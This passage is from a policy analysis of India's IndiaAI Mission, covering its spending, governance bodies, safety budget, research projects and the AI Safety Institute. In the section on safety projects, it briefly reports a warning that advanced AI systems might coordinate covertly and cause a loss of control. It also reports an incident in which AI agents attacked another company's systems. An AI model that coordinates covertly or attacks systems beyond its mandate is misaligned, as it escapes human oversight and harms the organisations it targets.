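Some official documents describe the fellowship target as if it had been met. The February 2026 backgrounder states that government programmes "are supporting" 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, but five months later there were still fewer than 700 fellowships.

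FutureSkills is also easy to confuse with FutureSkills PRIME, an online training programme that MeitY runs with the industry body NASSCOM. By February 2025, more than 1.68 lakh people had completed PRIME courses in AI and big data, about 250 times the number of IndiaAI fellowships awarded by July 2026. PRIME has trained far more people than the Mission, although an online course is much less demanding than a research degree.

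### Labs

The labs teach basic skills such as cleaning, labelling and organising data. IndiaAI began with 27 labs at centres run by a government training institute, and the rest are to go into vocational colleges and polytechnics. By July 2026 the government had approved 543 of these, bringing the number of approved labs to MeitY's target of 570.

Far fewer labs have opened than the 570 that the February backgrounder says the network "consists of". The Press Information Bureau reported in December 2025 that 31 had started, while *IndiaAI Mission* put the number at 27 in July 2026. The higher figure may include labs set up with companies. Both figures were well below the 120 that MeitY had planned for 2025–26. Meanwhile, approvals for colleges rose from 174 in February to 543.

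Opening the labs quickly may not be the best aim. Data labelling is a reasonable first job in AI for someone without a degree, but developers increasingly use AI models to do it, so a course that teaches little else could soon be out of date. Training in checking data and finding a model's mistakes would probably stay useful longer. The number of labs does not show which kind of training students get, or whether they find work afterwards.

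The Guidelines recommend training civil servants and regulators to buy and use AI responsibly, but none of the pillar's numerical targets covers them. Twenty AI tools are already deployed in public institutions and hundreds more are under consideration, so officials may need that training before most of the planned labs open.

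## The 2025 AI Governance Guidelines and their link to the Mission

MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* under the IndiaAI Mission on 5 November 2025. The Guidelines have no legal force of their own. They treat cheap GPUs, shared data and training as part of governing AI, which gives the government a reason to count the Mission's spending as governance. But they do not estimate what their recommendations would cost, or propose that recipients of the Mission's money take on safety duties in return.

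### Who wrote the Guidelines

Work on the guidelines began in 2023 with an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's senior scientist. A subcommittee of that group prepared a draft, which MeitY published for comment in January 2025, receiving more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee to review the submissions and write the final text, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras.

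Four of the 11 listed committee members held posts at IndiaAI, including its chief executive at the time, Abhishek Singh, and its chief operating officer, Kavita Bhatia. A fifth was a MeitY official. The others came from a university, the telecoms department, a law firm, a software industry think tank and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. No listed member came from a consumer or civil-liberties group. The committee also took some of its data from the Mission, including the funding terms for model builders that are inconsistent with the size of the government's stake in Sarvam.

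The Mission's managers therefore helped write a document that praises the Mission and recommends giving it more power. MeitY could hardly have excluded them, since few others knew the programme as well, but their involvement makes the Guidelines a weak source on whether the Mission's spending supports governance.

### The seven sutras

The committee adapted the sutras from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

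| Sutra | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | People need to trust the technology, the firms that build it and the bodies that supervise it |
| People First | Humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible |
| Innovation over Restraint | Other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution |
| Fairness and Equity | Developers should test for bias, especially against marginalised communities |
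| Accountability | Responsibility should depend on a firm's function, the risk of harm and the care it took |
| Understandable by Design | Users and regulators should get clear explanations, where technically feasible |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Systems should have safeguards and give early warning of faults, and developers should favour smaller models |

The sutra "Innovation over Restraint" applies only when other things are equal, which makes it closer to a tie-breaker than a general preference for industry. Other things are seldom equal, so a regulator assessing a medical tool with large benefits and serious risks would get little help from it. The committee also did not explain how to weigh one sutra against another.

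The last sutra bears directly on the Mission's funding. The committee wanted developers to build "lightweight" models that use fewer resources, while the Innovation Centre aims for very large ones. In practice, the Mission has funded both.

### Existing law and voluntary rules

The committee made recommendations in six areas: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. It decided that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. Regulators such as the Reserve Bank would use existing laws to govern how AI is used in their sectors, and would not regulate the underlying technology.

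An annex to the guidelines lists laws that apply to different types of harm. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code cover impersonation using deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos), and the Consumer Protection Act covers misleading advertisements for AI products. Some binding duties already apply to AI. For example, since 2022 CERT-In, the government's cyber emergency team, has required organisations to report security incidents within six hours.

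Existing laws cover some other harms poorly. For discrimination by AI recruitment tools, the committee listed four laws, on disabled people, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Tribes. A job applicant rejected because of religion might not have a remedy under any of them. The committee also relied on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which was not yet in force at the time.

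The committee found several gaps in existing law. The Information Technology Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries", including search engines and cyber cafes, from liability for what other people post, unless they modify the content. A chatbot writes its own answers, so the protection probably does not cover it, but the law does not make clear whether the developer, the business using the chatbot or the user is liable. The committee also wanted a review of the law against sex selection, because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus.

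For much of the rest, the committee preferred voluntary measures. Companies would adopt codes of practice, publish transparency reports on risks and tests, and set up ways for people to complain. Regulators could later make some of these measures compulsory. But the committee also recommended that the government "mandate" complaint procedures and "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors. It did not specify which legal powers the government would use.

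Voluntary rules have advantages when a technology changes quickly. The government can revise a code of practice in weeks, and a small company can follow one without hiring a compliance team. The committee also hoped that experience with voluntary measures would provide evidence for binding rules.

That plan depends on someone collecting the evidence. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies would report harm their systems cause without fear of penalties. But companies have little to gain from reporting their own failures, and those with the worst records have the most to hide. If few companies report, regulators will see little evidence of harm, and so little reason to replace the voluntary rules. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, with the same protection from penalties, would avoid this problem and place only a modest burden on them.

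A government backgrounder dated 15 February 2026 on the *India AI Governance Guidelines* acknowledges that current voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability", that it is not clear enough who is liable for harm, and that users often have no effective way to complain.

### How the Guidelines use the Mission

The committee defined governance broadly, to include education, infrastructure, diplomacy and institution-building as well as regulation. Its chapter on infrastructure therefore opens with what the Mission had achieved by August 2025, including GPUs, datasets and prototype applications.

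S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, wrote in a foreword that the success of all the Mission's pillars depends on the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, and that without trust and safety measures the rest of the spending might hold back the adoption of AI. That is hard to reconcile with giving this pillar 0.2% of the outlay.

The committee's best argument for linking the Mission to governance is that testing AI systems requires data and computing power. To check whether a lending tool treats Indian borrowers fairly, a developer needs what the committee called "evaluation datasets", which represent those borrowers and include known correct answers to compare with the tool's decisions. The developer also needs computing power to run the tool on many cases and to test whether its safeguards work with very large numbers of users. If only rich companies can afford the data and computing power, nobody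 else can check what those companies report.

The argument is sound, and acting on it would be cheap. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one. A university team could book eight H100s for about 26 days and stay just under the 5,000 GPU-hours that IndiaAI approves automatically. At Rs 153 per GPU-hour, this would cost about Rs 7.65 lakh, or Rs 4.6 lakh after the standard subsidy. Covering the full cost of 100 such projects would take less than Rs 8 crore, under 0.2% of the compute pillar's outlay.

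But the Mission does not appear to have prioritised spending on testing. Researchers, students and fellows together had only 0.8% of the committed GPU subsidy in October 2026, and some of that was presumably for building models rather than testing them. The government's published totals for AIKosh do not separate evaluation datasets from other datasets, so it is unclear whether the platform has the data that testers need.

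The committee also recommended "empowering" the Mission, along with ministries, regulators and state governments, to increase AI adoption by providing more infrastructure, data and computing. The recommendation gives the Mission no supervisory role.

The Guidelines give no cost or source of funds for any of their recommendations, though some would need money, including the incident database, training for police and civil servants, and tax rebates for small firms that buy certified AI products. The committee asked for "adequate resources" for the AI Safety Institute without naming an amount. The Guidelines also called for empowering the Mission, but three months after they came out, the finance ministry halved the Mission's budget.

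### Whether the money carries duties

The funding conditions known so far mostly protect the government's money and its access to what it funds. For example, the government pays model builders in instalments and claims a right to use their models. Sarvam's agreement to make its model open source extends access beyond the government, but users of subsidised GPUs do not have to share what they produce.

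The builders' contracts may contain safety duties that officials and news reports have not mentioned. MeitY could show whether they do by publishing the agreements with the commercial details removed. Until it does, the public cannot tell whether a company had to test its model for dangerous or biased behaviour in return for public money, or whether anyone checked the results.

The Guidelines list transparency reports, audits and complaint procedures as good practice for the whole industry, but do not require them or suggest making them a condition of the Mission's support. This omission is strange, because the committee was looking for ways to persuade companies to adopt voluntary measures. It suggested technical help, public certification, access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal protection) and venture capital for firms that innovate responsibly. Subsidised computing,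 which the Mission was already providing, would have been a more immediate incentive than any of these.

Because IndiaAI pays its grants in instalments, it could easily hold back the last one until a builder had published the results of agreed safety tests, including tests in the Indian languages the builder says its model supports. That would be a strong incentive for BharatGen, which has the programme's largest grant, but a weaker one for Sarvam, which has private money and could probably do without the last instalment.

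More conditions would also mean more paperwork. A student who needs 200 GPU-hours should not have to write a transparency report. Following the committee's principle of matching duties to risk, IndiaAI could exempt projects below the 5,000-hour threshold, require a short risk statement from larger ones, and demand full test results only from teams that train foundation models.

MeitY can also still add the committee's venture capital idea to the startup scheme's terms before most of the money is paid out.

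### The action plan by December 2026

The committee sorted its proposals into short-, medium- and long-term actions without giving dates. The only deadline in the document is a suggestion that MeitY might publish a schedule for compliance with the voluntary measures within 9 to 12 months, which would have been by early November 2026.

| Action | Phase | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Group (AIGG) | Short term | Formed in April 2026 under another name |
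| Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) | Short term | Formed in April 2026 |
| Indian framework for classifying AI risks | Short term | Still a recommendation in February 2026 |
| Circular explaining how existing laws apply to AI | Short term | Still a recommendation in February 2026 |
| National AI incident database | Groundwork in the short term, operation in the medium term | Still a recommendation in February 2026 |
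| Changes to existing laws and rules | Proposals in the short term, changes in the medium term | New rules on AI-generated content in 2026; copyright work behind schedule |
| New laws for emerging risks | Long term | Consultation paper overdue |

MeitY formed the AIGG on 13 April 2026 under the name AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* called it India's first formal, top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries.

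Its membership differs from the committee's proposal. The committee wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair, with seats for the home and foreign ministries and for regulators such as the Reserve Bank, the competition authority and the Data Protection Board. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), the memo that created the group, made the electronics and IT minister, Vaishnaw, the chair. The other nine members include the scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, and the top civil servants for telecoms, economic affairs and science. Regulators and the home and foreign ministries have no seats.

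A minister as chair has more authority over other ministries than a scientific adviser would, and the economic affairs secretary, who comes from the finance ministry, could help the group get money for its plans. But the group's tasks include overseeing national initiatives on AI governance, and its chair runs the ministry responsible for the Mission, so the group would have to criticise its own chair if it wanted to criticise how the Mission uses its money. The absence of regulators is also odd, because the Guidelines rely on them to enforce the law in their sectors.

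Six of the group's nine tasks come almost word for word from the Guidelines. The other three concern jobs and the pace of adoption, which explains the word "Economic" in the group's name. They are to draw up a ten-year plan for deploying AI, assess its effects on the labour market in advance, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" based on whether India has the data, skills, laws and capacity to help affected workers. The "defer" category is one of the few official ideas in India for holding back a use of AI, though the criteria do not include the safety of the system itself.

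According to IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, the group will speed up coordination and follows recommendations in both the Guidelines and the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual report on the economy. However, MeitY's memo contains no meeting schedule or budget, and there seems to be no public report of a meeting since.

TPEC, which advises the group, has a similar overlap because Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, chairs TPEC and convenes the group. According to Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026), TPEC's other members are Ravindran, Rajat Moona of IIT Gandhinagar, and representatives of three industry bodies (Nasscom for software, the Data Security Council of India, and MAIT for hardware). The committee had also suggested experts in law and national security, but none of the named members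 obviously fills either role.

Industry therefore has half the seats on a body whose work includes finding gaps in regulation. The industry representatives bring useful knowledge of how companies build and sell AI, but they also have a reason to argue that a gap does not need a new rule. An independent lawyer or a consumer group could challenge them.

News On Air's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) describes TPEC as a source of expert advice on policy, regulation and India's position in international forums. TPEC had announced no meetings or priorities when it was formed. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* lists briefing AIGEG on matters of national importance as one of the committee's tasks, so TPEC may do much of its work in private.

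The clearest legal change since the Guidelines is a set of amended rules for online platforms. According to the February backgrounder, the 2026 rules give platforms less time to remove unlawful AI-generated material. The rules are binding and address a harm the committee had singled out for immediate action.

Work on copyright has moved more slowly. The drafting committee left the question of whether AI may be trained on copyrighted works to a separate government panel, though it favoured letting developers copy works for analysis, with some protection for copyright owners. The panel finished a first paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. The second paper was still not ready in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The delay leaves the Mission's model builders unsure what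 Indian text they may legally train on.

A lack of money does not explain why the other short-term work was unfinished in February. A circular on existing laws would take a few lawyers some months to write, and the annexes to the Guidelines already contain a rough draft. The incident database could build on a standard that the telecoms department's engineering centre had already drafted for how such databases should record and classify incidents.

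### The move towards an AI law

The government kept to the committee's position at first. On 19 December 2025 it told the upper house of Parliament that existing laws and sector regulators were enough and that India did not need a single AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

By the spring, that position was weakening. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported on 29 April that AIGEG, formed 16 days earlier, was set to argue for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of large language models and chatbots.

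Vaishnaw changed the government's public position in October. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he went further and said that the risks were now serious enough to call for a law, as Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported.

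EconoTimes noted that he did not explain why he had changed his mind. The shift is compatible with the Guidelines, because the committee based its advice on the risks as it saw them in 2025 and expected new laws eventually. But the government has reached the last phase of the action plan while parts of the first phase may be incomplete. Without a risk framework or records of incidents, officials will have less evidence for deciding which systems a law should cover and how strict it should be.

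The paper was still overdue on 6 December. Hindustan Times linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption, and to the advanced models that MeitY cited. A short delay is reasonable if new models have made a draft out of date, but AI developers release stronger models every few months, so the same reason could justify waiting indefinitely. The government could instead publish the paper with its open questions marked, since a consultation is meant to collect views before anything is final.

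### Building capacity and making rules

Supporters of the government's approach can argue that India has to build capacity before it regulates AI. The drafting committee found that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to judge the AI products they buy or supervise how they are used. A strict law would achieve little if the people enforcing it could not tell a safe system from an unsafe one. India would also have less influence over AI if it had no developers, data or computing power of its own.

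The government can also build rules into infrastructure, which the committee called a "techno-legal" approach. Its main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a system India first used for financial data. A person gives permission through a digital token, and the system releases their data only for the purpose the token allows. In a version for AI training, a developer could not use a record without a valid token, and an auditor could later check which records went into the model. The committee acknowledged that such privacy tools can make models perform worse and do little to control how people use a finished model.

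This is the most convincing case for treating the Mission's spending as governance. If AIKosh or the proposed data trust enforced permissions in this way, spending on them would fund part of a regulator's work. AIKosh could build on the control it already gives contributors over who uses their data. But the Datasets Platform has under 2% of the Mission's outlay, and the argument does not apply to a GPU subsidy that comes with no duties.

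The Mission's funding conditions also have limited reach. They can bind Sarvam or BharatGen, but not foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google, which have many users in India and do not need the Mission's support. If India relied on these conditions alone, it would impose duties on its own smaller developers but not on their largest competitors. Only general rules can cover both, so even well-designed funding conditions could not replace a law.

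Critics can reasonably say that the government has put promoting AI first. The committee wrote that the main goal at this stage was to use AI for growth, development and competitiveness. The opening of the government's February summary reports progress in numbers of GPUs, datasets, students and labs, but gives no comparable figures for safety tests, complaints or enforcement.

Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology looked at AI in a similar way in its report on the effects of AI, presented on 30 March 2026, two weeks after its budget report. The opening chapter describes the government's intention to balance safeguards with innovation, then cites India's rise in global AI rankings as evidence that the approach is working. Those rankings measure things like research papers, patents, private investment and skilled workers, so a country could rise in them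 even if its citizens had no protection from a biased lending tool.

The drafting committee had hoped that parliamentary hearings would press companies to keep their voluntary promises. In five hearings between January 2025 and January 2026, the parliamentary committee's witnesses came from ministries and public agencies. Members of parliament questioned them at length about AI but did not examine what companies were doing.

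It is harder to show that promotion has displaced regulation, because the two have not competed for money. The Mission left most of its early budgets unspent, and most of the unfinished regulatory work needed little money. But promotion and regulation do compete for the attention of a small group of officials. MeitY runs the Mission, convenes AIGEG, chairs TPEC and is preparing the consultation paper. The drafting committee cited limited regulatory capacity as one reason India needed better coordination, but the new bodies have added to the duties of the same minister and the same top civil servant.

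## The budget for AI safety and the IndiaAI Safety Institute

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar has Rs 20.46 crore of the Mission's Rs 10,371.92 crore, or about 0.2%. It pays for research projects on responsible AI and for the IndiaAI Safety Institute (AISI). The government announced the institute in January 2025 but apparently had not formally set it up by October 2026.

### Rs 20.46 crore over five years

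MeitY told Parliament in December 2024, and again in February 2025, that the safety pillar's outlay was Rs 20.46 crore. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology printed the same amount in its March 2026 report on the effects of AI, but the ministry's submission is undated and may be much older than the report. An answer MeitY gave Parliament on 13 February 2026 is a better check. According to an analysis of that answer on veda.ng, a personal website, the pillar's outlay was still about a fifth of the amount for overheads. The government has therefore probably not raised the sum, although the pillar must now also pay for a safety institute.

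The February answer listed each pillar's outlay but not its spending, so there is still no public figure for what the Mission has spent on safety. According to the answer, IndiaAI had received a total of Rs 400.94 crore by 9 February 2026. Even if the safety pillar had spent its whole five-year outlay by then, which is very unlikely, that would be only 5% of the total.

Spread evenly over five years, the outlay comes to about Rs 4.1 crore a year. Sarvam's GPU subsidy, at Rs 98.68 crore, is nearly five times the pillar's five-year total. The government spent Rs 65 crore, more than three times the pillar's outlay, on organising the AI summit of February 2026, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*.

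### The 13 projects

IndiaAI chose the pillar's research projects in two rounds. In the first, it picked eight of more than 2,000 proposals, according to Inshorts' *Govt selects 8 responsible AI projects under IndiaAI mission*. The second round opened on 10 December 2024, and a committee selected five of more than 400 proposals, according to Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). The total was still 13 a year later, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

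| Theme | Builder | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| *First round* | | |
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Remove the influence of particular data from generative models |
| Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Generate artificial data to reduce bias in datasets |
| Bias mitigation | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reduce bias in health care systems |
| Explainability | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Pune; Mindgraph Technology | Explainable AI for security that also protects privacy |
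| Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Train models without exposing personal data |
| Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Assess how fair a model is |
| Algorithm auditing | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source auditing toolkit |
| Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Track-LLM, which assesses transparency and risk in language models |
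| *Second round* | | |
| Deepfake detection | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Saakshya, a detection and governance framework |
| Deepfake detection | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic directorate | AI Vishleshak, for audio, video and handwritten signatures |
| Deepfake detection | IIT Kharagpur | Detect fake voices in real time |
| Bias mitigation | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Measure gender bias in language models for farming |
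| Penetration testing | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, which probes generative AI for security weaknesses |

Some of these themes address problems that a law alone cannot solve. If a person asks a developer to delete their data, for example, the developer can remove it from a database, but a model trained on it may still reproduce parts of it. Retraining the model without that data would be very expensive. Machine unlearning is an attempt to adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. It is hard to prove that the adjustment has removed the data's influence without making the model worse at everything else.

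The first round was mostly about data, privacy and fairness. Three of the five projects in the second round detect deepfakes. None of the 13 titles mentions the dangers of highly capable AI agents, although the committee that drafted the Guidelines warned that advanced systems might coordinate covertly and cause a loss of control. Anvil comes closest, but it tests only whether people can attack an AI system.

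That gap has become harder to defend. In October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said there was a dire need for regulation and guardrails. According to Business Standard, his examples were Mythos, a restricted model from Anthropic, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

The pillar probably did not run short of applicants, given how many proposals it received, whereas the compute pillar has struggled to find enough users for its GPUs. Many of the proposals may have been weak, but IndiaAI chose only one project for each of the eight themes in the first round, so it may well have turned down good ones.

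### Who might use the tools

The official announcements give each project's title and builder but no cost, timetable or test results. In 2025 Kavita Bhatia, then the Mission's chief operating officer, said four of the first eight tools would probably appear on AIKosh between September and December that year, according to Watsoo's *How IndiaAI’s New AI Solutions Will Make Tech More Trustworthy*. There seems to be no public confirmation that they appeared, and no public count of downloads or users. Two of the 13 projects show why people will adopt some tools more readily than others.

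IIT Mandi is developing AI Vishleshak with a likely user, the forensic services directorate of Himachal Pradesh, a northern state. The directorate's examiners could use the tool to check whether a recording or signature is genuine. The project's full title sets out three aims that suit this work: resisting attempts to fool the tool, explaining its results, and handling material unlike the examples it learned from. Explanations are particularly useful in court, where a judge needs more than a score. The directorate has not published any cases in which it has used the tool, so its involvement shows a need for AI Vishleshak but not that the tool works.

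ParakhAI is a framework and toolkit for participatory audits, in which the people an algorithm affects help to examine it. For instance, farmers could help to test a tool that decides who gets crop insurance, because they would notice errors that a software engineer might miss. The code is meant to be open source, so anyone could run an audit at little cost. But an auditor also needs access to the system, and no general rule in India requires a company or ministry to provide it. Audits are voluntary under the Guidelines, so the toolkit may have few users among organisations that want to hide problems.

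The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a standards body in the telecoms department, could help some of the other tools reach users. It is a partner in three of the projects. If it wrote the fairness tool into a standard, and a ministry required that standard when buying AI, companies would have a commercial reason to use the tool. MeitY could create a similar incentive by requiring the relevant tools for the applications the Mission pays for.

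### How the safety institute works

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test AI models for risks and develop ways of measuring those risks. More than twenty countries endorsed their role at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. India joined the ministerial statement there, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) interpreted this as a sign of political interest in an Indian institute.

In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house, asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser and not a regulator. The minister did not answer either way. In MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), he said that the government had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies about what the institute should do and how it should operate. Eleven months later the Guidelines made the institute an adviser, at least on paper. AISI is to provide technical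 expertise, conduct research and safety tests, and develop draft standards, while regulators in each sector keep the power to enforce the law.

The government chose a hub-and-spoke model, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The Mission hosts the hub, and universities, research bodies and companies join it to carry out projects. Each partner sets up its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the institute divides the work among the cells and can change what each one does, according to IndiaAI. Institutions had until 9 June 2025 to apply. The call listed seven areas of work, according to fundsforNGOs:

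- AI safety research
- legal and ethical frameworks
- data standards
- training
- product development
- testing and evaluation
- metrology, the science of measurement

This arrangement suits a small budget. Universities already have professors, students and laboratories, so the Mission can pay for some of those people's time and use existing facilities instead of building a new institute. The arrangement also lets the government draw on people who know different languages and fields. But professors have other duties, and a dozen part-time teams may struggle when the government wants a powerful, newly released model tested within days.

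Official accounts of the institute's status conflict:

| Date | Source | Status of the institute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Foreword to the Guidelines by S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary | The Mission "has instituted" it |
| 27 July 2026 | Government release, as summarised by Ease My Prep | It "has been set up" |
| 29 July 2026 | Minister's reply to the Lok Sabha | It "is being established" |
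| 7 October 2026 | The Mission's chief operating officer | More projects to follow its "formal constitution" |

Ease My Prep, which prepares candidates for civil service exams, may have simplified the July release. But the minister's wording two days later, reported in *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs*, is hard to reconcile with Krishnan's from the previous November. Most likely, some partners have begun work under the institute's name, but no formal order defines its powers, leadership and funding. A Hindustan Times opinion article on 1 October, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), treated India as still lacking one.

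The delay matters because AISI needs a settled status for some of its work. A foreign developer is unlikely to give an unreleased model to a network of university teams unless someone can sign an agreement and take responsibility for the model's security. MeitY does not appear to have published a budget or staff number for the institute, so it is unclear how much of the Rs 20.46 crore remains for it after the 13 projects.

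### Tests, standards and international work

AISI does not seem to have published an evaluation of any model the Mission has funded, including Sarvam's and BharatGen's. The builders may have run their own safety tests, and a partner cell may have tested a model privately, but a hospital or ministry could not use either kind of test to decide whether to trust the model.

The institute does not appear to have published any draft standards either. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Vatsa's complaint carries some weight because IIT Jodhpur leads two of the pillar's 13 projects. It may soon be out of date, though, since the project on gender bias in farming models is meant to produce public resources for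 benchmarking.

Indian benchmarks would be useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Marathi or Assamese. Foreign tests are also unlikely to cover caste bias well. A basic set could be inexpensive. At an assumed Rs 200 to write and check each question, 10,000 questions in each of India's 22 constitutionally recognised languages would cost Rs 4.4 crore. That is slightly more than the safety pillar's average annual budget, but less than a twentieth of Sarvam's GPU subsidy.

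Testing the Mission's own models would also raise a conflict of interest. AISI belongs to the same programme that selects and pays the model builders, and a bad result would embarrass the officials who chose them. AISI's use of partner institutions could add to the problem. According to MeitY, BharatGen's academic partners include IIT Madras and IIT Mandi, which both also work on deepfake tools for the safety pillar. If either hosted an AISI cell, the institute should not ask that cell to assess BharatGen. AISI could reduce these risks by assigning the tests to an institution with no stake in the model and publishing the results, good or bad, on a fixed date.

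Shrivastava argued in October that the United States and China should not write the rules for AI safety alone. The two countries had agreed in late September to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, and planned further talks for November. He wanted India, as a leader of the Global South, to be part of the consultation. Hindustan Times similarly warned that if India waited, others would define what AI safety means for developing countries.

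India's size and its many AI users give it a claim to take part in such talks, but it would have more influence if it contributed its own test results, such as evidence of how leading models behave in Indian languages. Other governments cannot easily produce this evidence, and AISI could do much of the testing on models already on sale in India, without special access from their developers.

### Is Rs 20.46 crore enough?

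The outlay for the safety pillar does not appear to have risen in response to Krishnan's claim that every pillar depends on it or the drafting committee's advice that AISI "should be resourced".

The best defence of the sum is that safety work costs much less than computing. Drafting a standard takes experts, meetings and some testing, but not thousands of GPUs. A pillar's budget is therefore a poor guide to its importance. AISI could also use GPUs paid for by the compute pillar, in which case the Rs 20.46 crore would not have to cover its largest technical expense.

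The government can also point out that the Mission does not pay for most AI regulation. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, supervises how banks use AI and pays for this from its own budget. All the regulators' spending on AI would add up to much more than the safety pillar's, although nobody seems to have calculated the total.

Both arguments are sound, but they do not show that Rs 20.46 crore is enough. If we assume that a researcher costs Rs 40 lakh a year, including equipment and travel, the pillar's average annual budget would pay for ten people and leave nothing for the 13 projects. Other AI research in India gets far more. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reports that the government allocated Rs 990 crore to three AI centres of excellence at leading institutes. That is Rs 330 crore each, or 16 times the safety pillar's outlay.

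The regulators' budgets also leave a gap, because regulators oversee uses of AI and not the underlying technology. The Reserve Bank might examine a bank's lending tool, but it has no obvious reason to test whether the general-purpose model behind it could help with cyberattacks. AISI is best placed to do that. Many regulators would also need its technical help to oversee uses of AI.

The Mission could find more money for safety within its own budget. Moving a fifth of the Rs 102.69 crore for overheads and contingencies would double the safety pillar's outlay, and the Mission is likely to leave far larger sums unspent. A lack of money is therefore probably not the institute's main constraint at present. It first needs a formal constitution and permanent staff, and a larger outlay would do little good if MeitY had nobody to spend it on.

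### Safety institutes abroad

Canada is a fairly close comparison because its institute also works largely through outside researchers. Its April 2024 federal budget set aside 50 million Canadian dollars (roughly Rs 300 crore) for the institute over five years. That is about 15 times the outlay for India's safety pillar, which has to fund both the institute and the research projects. Lower Indian salaries close part of the gap, but even if everything cost a quarter as much in India, Canada's money would buy nearly four times as much.

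The United Kingdom started with more money, giving £100 million (roughly Rs 1,000 crore) in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute's mandate is also more expensive, because it employs its own technical staff to test the most advanced models, sometimes before release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

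These are founding sums rather than current budgets, so they show roughly what each kind of institute costs to start. An institute on Canada's scale, rather than Britain's, would be enough for much of the work of testing Indian-language models and checking for caste bias. At Rs 300 crore, it would take about 3% of the Mission's outlay.

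## Viksit Bharat 2047 as the stated reason for the spending

Ministers present the IndiaAI Mission as a step towards Viksit Bharat, the goal of a developed India by 2047. India would have to grow faster than it ever has over such a long period to get there. The goal includes no target for AI, so nobody can use it to judge whether the Mission's money is well spent.

### What "developed" means

Deccan Herald's *The long road to Viksit Bharat* points out that "developed country" has no agreed definition. Indian officials mostly define it by income level. In a 2024 approach paper, the government think tank NITI Aayog wrote that India should become a $30 trillion economy with an income of $18,000 per person by 2047, according to IndBiz's *India sets ambitious target to become a US$ 30 trillion economy* (2024). When the paper came out, India's economy was worth $3.36 trillion, or $2,392 per person.

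The government also has social aims. *Mission Statement of Viksit Bharat* (2025) lists zero poverty, good schooling for every child, affordable health care, and a fully skilled workforce with meaningful employment. India could reach an average income of $18,000 per person and still miss all of these aims if that income is unevenly distributed.

The Viksit Bharat 2047 goal has no budget of its own. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), Parliament's upper house, that Viksit Bharat was "not a project per se" but a vision document still in preparation, so the question of giving states money for it did not arise. In March 2025 the planning minister told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that NITI Aayog was coordinating ten groups of senior civil servants who were preparing the document, which was meant to help ministries plan their schemes and policies.

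### The growth it requires

Ashok Lahiri, NITI Aayog's vice-chairman, estimates that income per person must rise from about $2,813 in 2026 to around $18,000 by 2047, according to Policy Circle's *Viksit Bharat 2047 faces a hard growth arithmetic*. The constant yearly rate that turns the first figure into the second over 21 years is:

(18,000 ÷ 2,813)^(1/21) − 1 ≈ 9.2%

Artha Global's *The Road to Viksit Bharat @ 2047* (2025) gives a slightly higher figure of 9.6%.

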